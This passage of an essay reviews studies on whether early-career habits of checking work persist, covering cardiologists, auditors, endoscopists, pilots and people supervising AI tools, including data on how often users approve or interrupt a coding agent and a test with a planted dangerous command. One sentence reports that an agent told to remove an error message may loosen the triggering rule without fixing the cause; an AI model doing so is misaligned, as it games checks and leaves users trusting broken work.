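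When cardiologists moved to a new region, the share of their patients who had the procedure early changed by about two-thirds of the difference between the two regions' rates. On average, a cardiologist who moved from a region with a 40% rate to one with a 55% rate would rise to about 50%. The change came within the first year, and over the next seven years or so, cardiologists' rates moved no closer to those of their new colleagues.

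When Molitor compared hospitals instead of whole regions, the shift was larger, at about 0.8 points for each point of difference. But among cardiologists in the same hospital, those who had come from more aggressive regions still treated patients more aggressively. Differences in which patients they were assigned seemed too small to explain the gap.

Molitor also tested whether doctors chose regions that suited them. This is an unlikely explanation, because cardiologists who later moved to aggressive regions had been no more aggressive than their colleagues before the move. The results also barely changed when Molitor looked only at hospitals that could perform the procedure, so equipment was not the main reason either.

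Cardiologists who moved more than eight years after finishing their training adapted about as much as those who moved earlier. This finding conflicts with the strictest version of the imprinting idea, under which people should become harder to change once the sensitive period is over.

### How both results can be right

The cardiologist who went from 40% to 50% has mostly adapted, which is Molitor's main point. But a researcher who compared this doctor with colleagues who had always worked in the new region would find a five-point difference and could trace it to the doctor's past. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison. A habit can therefore mostly fade in new surroundings and still leave a measurable imprint.

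The work differs too. A cardiologist treating a heart attack depends on emergency staff, nurses and technicians, and Molitor suggests that these teams may explain why cardiologists change how they practise so abruptly when they move. A family doctor deciding whether to order another scan has fewer colleagues to adapt to. The cost of a year's care also reflects many small decisions, most of which nobody may ever question.

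The two studies also use different information about a doctor's past. Chen and colleagues knew where each doctor had trained, whereas Molitor knew where each cardiologist had worked before moving, which could be the second or third place in their career. If training gave a cardiologist a lasting preference that showed both before and after the move, Molitor's method would count it as part of the doctor's own style and would not show where it came from.

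The studies conflict on which habits persist most. In Molitor's data, doctors who moved to less aggressive hospitals kept more of their old style than those who moved to more aggressive ones, so the habit of intervening persisted more than the habit of holding back. In the study by Chen and colleagues, training made the most difference in high-spending regions, where doctors from low-spending programmes continued to spend comparatively little. That suggests the habit of holding back persists more, although the confidence intervals overlap. This evidence cannot show whether a careful reviewer in a careless office changes more than a careless reviewer in a careful one.

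Both studies measure what doctors did, which leaves open whether new surroundings changed their judgement or only their conduct. If only their conduct changed, a return to the old conditions would bring back the old practice. *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) suggests that judgement can change too. The study covered 2,714 American internists who passed their first certifying exam in or after 2002, moved to another region, and took a second exam about ten years later. For some questions on each exam, the right answer was the least intensive treatment, so a doctor who reflexively chose to do more would get them wrong.

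Among doctors with the same score on questions about when to hold back in the first exam, those who had moved to the most intensive regions later scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on such questions than those who had moved to the least intensive ones. This is the difference between the 44th and 53rd percentiles, but only about half a question out of the 16 or so on a typical exam. Doctors face no pressure from patients or local custom in an exam, so those in intensive regions seem to have become slightly worse at recognising when to hold back. However, the doctors had chosen where to live, and the study leaves out anyone who never took the second exam.

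### Half-lives and the years before promotion

The simplest way to describe fading is with a half-life, the time a gap takes to shrink by half. If a gap starts at *G* points and has a half-life of *h* years, then after *t* years it is

*G × (1/2)^(t/h)*

Suppose two groups join the same company, one from firms where people review 70% of AI output and one from firms where they review 50%. These figures are invented. The table shows how the 20-point gap changes under three assumptions. In the last column, two-thirds of the gap closes at once and the rest remains, as with the cardiologists in Molitor's study.

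| Years after joining | Half-life of 5 years | Half-life of 20 years | Two-thirds closes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 points | 19.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 10 points | 16.8 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 14.1 points | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 10 points | 6.7 points |

A researcher who surveyed both groups after one year would conclude that habits hardly fade in the first two cases and mostly disappear in the third. But after about eight years, the third pattern leaves a larger gap than a five-year half-life does. A single survey therefore cannot show which pattern people are following. The last column is calculated as if the remainder never fades, but Molitor's data stop eight years after a move.

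The persistence view depends on early habits lasting until people become managers, so the half-life matters. If recruits take ten years to become managers and their habits have a half-life of five years, three-quarters of the difference between carefully and carelessly trained recruits will be gone by the time they are promoted. AI-native managers would then check about as much as pre-AI managers under the same conditions. With a half-life of 20 years, about 70% of the difference would remain at promotion and half ten years later.

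If the doctors' spending gap was an imprint, it lasted long enough for someone to reach a first management post. Among the insurance staff whose old habits held back their performance, the effect did not detectably fade. Neither result shows how quickly the habit of reviewing other people's work fades, let alone the habit of reviewing AI.

A half-life also describes only the gap between the two groups. If the gap is five points after ten years, the first group might check 70% and the second 65%, because the careless recruits learned from their new colleagues. Or the first might have fallen to 55% while the second stayed at 50%. Both outcomes give the same half-life but very different amounts of checking, so a study of how habits fade also has to record how much each group checks.

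### Auditors who started in a downturn

The closest evidence on an imprinted habit of checking comes from auditors in China. In *Long-Term Impact of Economic Conditions on Auditors' Judgment*, He, Kothari and colleagues asked whether auditors who began work in an economic downturn were more sceptical years later, as partners in charge of audits. Companies under pressure in a downturn have more reason to overstate their results, so a new auditor may learn early to doubt what clients say.

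In *How Economic Conditions Affect Auditors' Judgment* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), four researchers describe their study of 8,163 audits from 2006 to 2011. They looked mainly at audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors have a company make to its figures before publication. Partners who had started their careers in a downturn made adjustments more often, and the effect was stronger for more severe downturns. Starting when regulators were investigating many failed audits had a similar effect.

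Frequent corrections could also come from a fussy or gloomy auditor, so He and colleagues looked at other outcomes. The downturn partners corrected profits upward as well as downward, which gloom would not explain. When they made no adjustment, they were more likely to issue a modified opinion, which formally qualifies their approval of the accounts. The companies they audited were less likely to misstate their reports or face regulatory action. This last result matters most because it suggests that the extra corrections removed real errors.

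The downturn partners billed slightly more hours, but the results held after the researchers accounted for this. Of the three parts of a review habit, time spent looking therefore seems to explain less of the difference than what these partners recognised or were willing to insist on.

Large audit firms, with their standard procedures, did not seem to reduce the difference between partners either. This counts against the circumstance view, under which strong rules should make people with different training behave alike.

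He and colleagues describe the link they found as not necessarily causal. Audit firms can be choosier in a downturn, and might hire more sceptical people. The researchers found no systematic differences in the recruits' degrees, universities, subjects, sex or Communist Party membership, but these don't measure scepticism. Risky companies may also press for a lenient partner, in which case some of the difference in misstatements reflects the companies. He and colleagues point out that companies could do this only if some partners were already more lenient than others.

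The researchers' summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it cannot show how strong the habit was or how quickly it faded. The partners' early attitude outlasted a change in the economy, but they had stayed in a profession that kept reinforcing it by requiring scepticism and penalising its absence. A manager who leaves auditing for a sales department would be a harder test of whether the attitude lasts.

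If AI review works like auditing, the result about investigations suggests that AI-native managers will differ considerably from one another, depending on what went wrong in their first years. Someone who starts work just after their employer has published a report full of invented sources may learn to distrust AI output, while someone who joins the same firm in a year without such an incident may not.

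Auditors can also become more careful long after their training. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (2019) studied auditors who had a client involved in a major environmental accident. Afterward they charged their other clients more and took longer to report, both signs of extra work, and in a survey they reported doing more procedures to reduce environmental risk. *The Effect of Public Firm Audit Regulation on Private Firm Auditing* found that when a stricter rule applied to audits of public companies, the same partners also became stricter with private clients, whom the rule did not cover. Later experience can therefore change early habits, and a single bad experience may change them more than ten years of gradual fading.

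### When an old habit no longer fits

A habit can persist after it stops being useful. In *Imprint-environment Fit and Performance*, Tilcsik (2014) tested this idea of fit by tracking the performance of professionals at two information technology services firms and interviewing some of them. Tilcsik compared how well the firm was doing when each person joined with how well it was doing later. *Best job performance comes from match between first and later work experiences* (2015) reports that people did best when the two were similar. Those who had joined in good times had no general advantage over those who had joined in bad times.

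The same early habits can earn a consultant good ratings in one period and poor ratings in another. In an invented example, Ana joined a consulting firm when money was plentiful and learned to bring in specialists and test every option. Ben joined during cuts and learned to deliver something adequate with two people. In a boom, Ana's projects impress clients while Ben's look thin. When the firm runs short of money, Ben finishes on budget and Ana does not, so his ratings rise above hers even though neither has changed how they work.

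In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Tilcsik adds that joining at either extreme can be a disadvantage if extremes are rare, because the person will seldom meet such conditions again. Someone who joins in a year between the extremes is prepared for more of the conditions that follow. In *Remembrance of Things Past* (2012), Tilcsik applies the same reasoning to a newcomer's first place in the office's network of working relationships.

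This makes it harder to tell from performance how much early habits have faded. If Ana's ratings fall over ten years, her habits may have weakened, or the firm may have changed so that they no longer suit it. Telling which would require observing what she does directly.

AI tools change so quickly that a review habit learned on one is likely to fit later ones poorly. A recruit who starts with a tool that often invents references learns to look up every reference. Five years later, the references may nearly all be real while the remaining errors are in the reasoning. If the recruit still checks only the references, the habit will have survived intact but will catch very few errors.

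### When AI arrives and nobody moves

All this evidence concerns people whose surroundings changed because they moved or because the economy changed. Most pre-AI managers encountered generative AI in jobs they already had, among colleagues they already knew. No study shows whether habits fade at the same speed in that situation, so the best guide is which of the likely causes of fading and persistence are present.

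A cardiologist who joins a new hospital finds an established local practice and can adopt most of it within a year. When an office first starts using AI, there is no established practice to adopt, and the most experienced people may know no more about the tool than the trainees. At first this should favour old habits, because managers have little else to go on. But once a few respected people start forwarding AI drafts unread, the others have a local custom to copy, and Molitor's results suggest they could copy it quickly.

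Familiar colleagues may also protect the habit. In the study by Weng et al., doctors who practised alone scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the questions about holding back than doctors in group practices. One of many possible reasons is that colleagues notice and correct one another. A manager who stays in the same workplace keeps that check as long as the colleagues maintain their own standards and the company does not replace them with software.

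When junior staff begin to use AI, their manager's work changes more than the work of most people who change workplaces. A cardiologist who moves to a new city still sees heart attacks, whereas the manager receives more drafts and longer ones, without the clumsy writing that used to prompt a closer look. AI changes the manager's working conditions much as joining a new team changes the cardiologist's, even though the manager has not moved.

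Managers also need to keep using the skill. Doctors who moved between regions kept treating patients themselves, and audit partners kept auditing. A manager who used to write forecasts and now approves them gets less practice at the work through which they learned to spot a wrong one. A study of endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, raises the possibility that even experienced specialists lose some skill when they practise less.

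Early habits may be least affected by a change of workplace when people still face consequences for their work. Audit partners who start in a downturn, or who live through a client's accident, have a reason to remember it because their profession keeps holding them responsible. The same can be true of a manager in an office that has just adopted AI, but only if someone traces errors back to the person who approved the work. Otherwise, a manager can stop checking for months without finding out what harm it did.

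## Whether people trained before AI keep checking its work

If review habits are imprinted early in a career, managers trained before AI should keep checking its output even where nobody requires it. Researchers can already begin to test this. Surveys record what managers think of human review, usage logs record how often people intervene, and tests of doctors and pilots measure how well they perform once automation has become routine.

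### What managers say about human review

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy in the summer of 2026. The questionnaires went to chief executives, and 71.3% of respondents were at least 50 years old, so most started work decades before generative AI.

Respondents imagined that their firm needed extra capacity for the long term. About half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as data maintenance and simple research. The others read about complex tasks that call for judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. All respondents then rated how important it would be for a human to review the AI's results critically, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The average rating was 4.32 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex tasks.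 The difference is small partly because the average for standardised tasks was already within 0.68 points of the maximum.

Two-thirds of the respondents used AI themselves at least several times a week. After adjustment, their ratings differed from the other respondents' by 0.003 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.13 points. Frequent use does not seem to have persuaded these managers that review is unnecessary. Managers at firms that used more kinds of AI application gave slightly higher ratings, by about 0.06 points for each additional kind.

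This is good evidence that pre-AI managers support an oversight norm, but it does not show whether they look at AI work, recognise its mistakes or act on them. The question did not cover who would do the reviewing, or when respondents had last opened an AI-written document and found a mistake in it. A manager could answer 5 and still leave the reviewing to an assistant. Rost and Stephany adjusted for age but did not report whether older and younger managers gave different ratings, and the sample probably included too few AI-native managers to compare.

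Most firms in the same survey expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. But 31.3% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced employees, the figures were 24.9% and 10.1%. Among information-economy firms with at least 100 employees, 43% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise AI, and the answers contradicted that prediction. The managers want human review, but few expect AI to make them hire more people who could do it. Unless AI frees a good deal of their existing staff's time, each reviewer will have more to read.

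*Is AI making your managers stupid?* (Wilson, 2026) reports a poll of 705 American workers by the website Omni Calculator, in which 54% of managers had AI check at least 70% of their writing before sending it, compared with 30% of experienced staff who manage nobody. The poll doesn't show whether either group checks AI's work. Wilson also describes a more relevant 2025 study of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. People with more confidence in generative AI tended to think less critically when using it, while people with more confidence in themselves tended to think more critically. A manager trained before AI who has done the work by hand may have that self-confidence, but it could weaken as the tools improve.

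### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Usage logs show what people do rather than what they consider important. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. Experienced users turn these requests off more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. According to Anthropic figures reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with 750 or more sessions let the agent run without step-by-step approval in over 40% of them, about twice the share among new users. Interruptions rise with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%.

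These trends can go together because users can stop an agent either by refusing to approve an action or by interrupting it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 actions and two of them are wrong. One user reviews each action and refuses the two wrong ones, so the log records 98 approvals and no interruptions. Another user turns off approval requests, watches the agent work and stops both errors by interrupting it twice. If the second user had missed one error, the log would still record more interruptions than it did for the first user, so a count of interruptions cannot establish who supervised better.

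An interruption usually means that the user was watching and noticed something, but people may also interrupt to add an instruction they forgot. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. The figures measure experience with the tool, not years at work, so they cannot separate people who trained before AI from those who trained with it.

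People who keep approval requests turned on may still not read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not necessarily a problem. But they can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, whereas a plan is a single decision about what the user wants.

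Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to see whether people would notice a bad request, and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

A single click combines looking, recognising and acting, so the overall figure does not show which of them failed. The decline over a session is more informative, because people are unlikely to forget within a few hours what a dangerous command looks like. Testers who met one late had probably stopped reading by then. This fits the circumstance view, since any careful habits the testers brought seem to have faded with repetition.

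The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to an office, because the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage a project of their own. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic did not break the results down by age or years at work. It also published them to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. That check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so a low number of approvals since then may only mean that a user kept the default setting.

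### Knowing the task compared with years at work

Long experience with a subject may help people even when it does not lead them to approve more steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. An AI system read each session and rated how well the user knew the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert.

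The experts gave the agent more freedom, but were also better at rescuing work that had gone wrong. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success in 15% of them, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of such sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These differences remained after Anthropic accounted for the kind and value of the task. They suggest that subject knowledge helps people recognise a problem and act on it.

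The study cannot show that experts check more, because the AI system based its ratings of expertise partly on what users asked to have verified and on who corrected whom. Someone who checked carefully was therefore more likely to be rated an expert.

The ratings also reflect a person's expertise in the task at hand rather than their career experience. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. Similarly, a finance director with 30 years' experience may be an expert when an agent reconciles accounts and a novice when it drafts a data-protection policy. As AI lets managers take on work outside their field, more of what they approve will be work they never learned to judge.

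### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Spotting an invented court case takes little skill, because a lawyer only has to look it up. When one reaches a judge, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience used ChatGPT for research and relied on several decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the document without reading the decisions, and the court fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000.

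The first lawyer had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. He thought it was something like a search engine and did not realise that it could make cases up. Cases that appear in a conventional legal database exist, so a lawyer trained on one has little reason to learn to check for invented cases. His training had prepared him for a different kind of error, much as old habits misled the recruits at the American insurer.

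One case cannot show whether senior lawyers are more or less careful than junior ones, and even a complete list of offending lawyers would be easy to misread. Suppose senior lawyers signed 60 out of 100 documents with invented citations and junior lawyers signed 40. If senior lawyers sign 80% of all court documents, the rate among juniors is more than two and a half times as high. The person who signs a document may also not be the one who used the AI. A useful comparison would therefore record who drafted and who checked each document, and how many AI-assisted documents each group filed without a mistake.

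### Endoscopists who worked with and without AI

Even managers who keep looking may become worse at recognising errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using an AI system to point out possible growths. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the clinics adopted it.

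The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% on days without AI in the three months afterwards. The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If AI caused the fall, their long experience of working without it did not protect them from the effect of relying on it for a few months.

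Detection depends on both looking and recognising, and Budzyń and colleagues did not measure them separately. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, which suggests that detection suffers because doctors look less.

But AI may not be the only cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, so the mix of patients may have changed. The doctors may also have been busier, since the clinics carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against blaming AI alone.

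The examinations with AI give another reason to doubt that dependence on AI alone caused the decline. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. If dependence were the only cause, doctors should have done at least as well as before when using AI. Extra work or a change in patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

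### Later studies of endoscopists

A Norwegian trial looked at what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The Polish study used a different measure, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

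| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer growths and three found more. However, the trial cannot rule out a real fall of about five percentage points in the experienced group, which would be almost as large as the loss in Poland.

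Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people work unaided again. For a manager, the weeks of heaviest AI use would then be the riskiest, but a period of doing the work by hand could restore the lost skill.

Japanese doctors who kept using AI for three years did not get worse at finding adenomas without it either, and those who were already good at finding them seemed to improve. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues reported this in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single hospital and that developers of the AI system had taken part in the research.

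Doctors disagree about which growths the Japanese study's AI helped to find. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI but only 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggest that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the figures rest on only 47 cancers, which averaged about two centimetres across, so differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. The worry still applies to office work, where software that highlights every awkward sentence could distract a manager from a wrong assumption.

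The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one, and called it an early signal. All these studies also test how well doctors search on their own, which is a different skill from judging an AI system's answer.

### Recent practice and early training among pilots

Airline pilots resemble pre-AI managers more closely in one respect, since they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had such pilots fly a demanding task by hand, and an examiner judged a significant proportion of them poor. Their performance depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than on their longer-term experience of hand flying.

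*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared two very different groups of pilots, who had to land by hand in a simulator after the autopilot failed.

| | Long-haul captains (27) | Short-haul first officers (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
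| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Pilots who strayed outside the required limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains did worse, despite having more than four times the flying hours. They had made about a fifth as many recent landings, but they were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice was not the only possible cause.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these explanations by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Captains should do worse on either fleet if time since flight school mattered most, while long-haul pilots of either rank should do worse if recent practice mattered most. Fleet was the strongest predictor of skill, and recent practice predicted skill better than time since flight school or total experience.

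This counts against the idea that people keep a skill because they learned it early. It does not show that early training is useless, because every pilot in these studies had received it. Someone who has never learned to fly by hand might do far worse than an out-of-practice captain and take much longer to recover.

Reviewing a report depends more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes earlier research in which pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills need only occasional practice once learned well, but cognitive skills need more frequent practice. In the 2014 study, Inside Science reports, pilots controlled the aircraft reasonably well but had more trouble keeping track of the flight in their heads. The researchers suggest that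 this ability may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. A manager who works through the reasoning in an AI-written forecast may likewise stay sharper than one who only approves the result.

People may not notice that they are out of practice. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. They had overestimated their own skills. Managers who rate human review 4 or 5 out of 5 could also be overestimating their ability to do it.

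## Whether people who start their careers with AI learn to check it

The endoscopists and pilots in these studies learned to work unaided before they relied on automation. People who start their careers with AI may never learn to do that. The worry about them combines three separate claims: they cannot recognise errors in AI output, they do not look for errors, and they do not think checking is their job.

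Suppose an AI system drafts a supplier contract with a 90-day notice period, but the company never accepts more than 30 days. Three recruits might each let the draft through for a different reason. Priya reads the clause but has never heard of the limit. Sam knows the limit but forwards the draft unread. Nora also knows the limit but assumes that the legal department checks contracts. The company signs the contract in each case, but teaching the limit would help only Priya.

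Researchers can test in an hour or two whether people recognise errors, so most experiments concern that skill. Evidence on people's checking habits, and on who they think is responsible for checking, comes mainly from interviews and workplace observation.

### What developers learn when AI helps with the work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to learn Trio, an add-on to the programming language Python that helps a program do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, using instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

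The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is slightly smaller than the gap between those averages. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill closest to review. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing their questions to the assistant.

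Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to find out why the scores differed. The typical developer with AI ran into one error while working, compared with three for the typical developer without it, so the AI group had fewer chances to see what a mistake looks like. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who fixed them on their own learned something that the quiz later tested.

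The recordings also showed six ways of using the assistant.

| What the developers did | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
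| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to find errors or confirm the code was right | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have scored well whatever they did. Still, the highest scorers also had the AI write their code, and differed from those who scored 39% mainly in asking about it afterwards. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. The lowest scores came from people who had the AI do their checking, which took them longer than any other method.

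The experiment does not show that young people learn less than older ones. More than half of the developers had been coding for at least seven years, only four had been coding for three years or less, and the AI group did worse at every level of experience. Participants took the quiz straight after a single session and were told to look for errors, so it could not show whether they would have looked unprompted or how much they would have learned over a year.

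The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, because the user does less.

### Experiments in law, medicine and customer service

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, separates how well people perform with AI from how well they perform later without it. Only their later performance without AI shows whether they have learned. Many workplace experiments measure performance with AI, where beginners often gain the most, and this can make beginners seem to be learning quickly.

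One of the few longer tests is a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) set out the plan, which was to give some lawyers a specialised tool for drafting and criticising patent claims and measure how it affected their work and their skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises the results. Lawyers wrote better drafts with the tool. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who had not, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not.

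Juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to score well and also more likely to score badly. These differences cancel out in the average, so a firm that looked only at the average would conclude that AI had made no difference to its trainees. Autor and colleagues take the split to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

An experiment with law students had a more encouraging result. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with the researcher Daniel Schwarcz, reports that students who had used AI to bring together legal materials later did better at applying the rules without it than students who had not used AI. The result surprised the researchers. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and that the effects of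 relying on AI for years are unknown.

The law students still had to apply the rules themselves, whereas some of the developers learning Trio gave the whole task to the AI. A study of high-school mathematics that Yao describes supports this explanation. Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better grades in practice but 17% worse grades in exams without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints improved practice grades without lowering exam grades. An employer could choose between similar tools for its trainees.

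Some skills seem to last. Yao also cites a study of a call centre where the AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they had it. Part of that gain may have come from more months in the job, and handling chats quickly is a different skill from noticing wrong answers.

Medical training is closer to checking, because reading a scan means looking for something abnormal. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), trainees learned to find cleft lips and palates in scans of unborn babies. Those who trained with AI generally scored higher over four rounds of training and exams. One junior radiologist in the AI group improved from 87.5% to 96% accuracy, while one in the other group fell from 88.5% to 83.5% and then rose to 94%. These scores are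 evidence of learning only if the trainees took the exams without the AI's help.

### Programmers who started before and after ChatGPT

None of these experiments compares people who started before AI with people who started after it. Yao's own study comes closer. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete at programming, from 2018 to 2025.

Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for the pattern it would produce in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. People who joined later showed more of this pattern, but the timing of the change did not closely match the release of GitHub Copilot in 2021 or ChatGPT in 2022.

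After ChatGPT's release, most users with a stronger pattern improved more slowly. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. But users who had also qualified for one of two elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person showed no significant loss. The difference between those who had qualified and those who had not was close to zero among people who joined before the AI tools existed, and largest among those who joined afterwards.

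At the university contest, AI-era entrants whose practice had moved further towards the pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams, though the result was borderline (p = 0.055). Yao explains this by selection, saying that the qualifying rounds admit people who used AI to practise more effectively and exclude those who let AI do the practice for them.

The pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use, because good programmers also solve more problems on the first try. Competitive programming also rewards writing code more than reviewing someone else's. But like the trial with patent lawyers, the study suggests that AI widens the differences among beginners, so we should not expect everyone who starts with AI to end up with the same skills.

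### What junior developers say about checking

People who can recognise an error may still not look for one. In three interview studies from 2026, software developers described how they work with AI.

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed 14 people in South Korea: eight students or recent graduates and six developers with at least six years' experience. Both groups described a loss of learning through failure. One student had seen only good examples and did not know what bad ones looked like. A senior developer defined seniority as knowing how work should not be done.

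Another student got the same grade in two similar courses, but felt they had learned much more in the one whose assignments AI could not do. This student had at first avoided using AI for assignments, but gave in when classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect marks. Time pressure similarly led a student to present unchecked AI material during an internship while privately wondering whether it was right. That student thought of checking, so the problem looks more like one of circumstances than of early training.

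Yu and Moon found their participants through their own contacts, and none of the eight juniors had yet started a career. The study is better evidence of how students learn than of how employees behave. One senior developer at a large company disagreed with the others and said that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, but with AI added.

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied working developers, mostly in the United States. Ten juniors with a year's experience or less spent 30 minutes using an AI agent to repair a web application with three hidden faults. Five senior developers had helped design the task, and another five reviewed what the juniors did. Half of the juniors fixed all three faults, and one fixed none.

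When the juniors knew the code well, they usually gave AI small tasks and read the results. One stopped the agent when it began making irrelevant changes, because the right fix needed only three lines. When the code was unfamiliar, some let the agent do almost everything, while others avoided it or rejected all its suggestions. Neither approach worked reliably. The junior who fixed nothing had been wary of letting the agent edit code in a language they hardly knew. Another, who knew little about the software, relied heavily on the agent and fixed only one fault.

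The senior developers described problems they expected juniors to miss. If a developer tells an agent to remove an error message, the agent may loosen the rule that triggered the message without fixing the cause, and a beginner might accept that. One senior complained that juniors take whatever passes the tests and move on without asking whether anyone can maintain it. However, no senior attempted the repair under the same conditions, and the researchers had shown the reviewers all three faults before they looked at the juniors' work. The study therefore cannot show how many more errors a senior would have caught.

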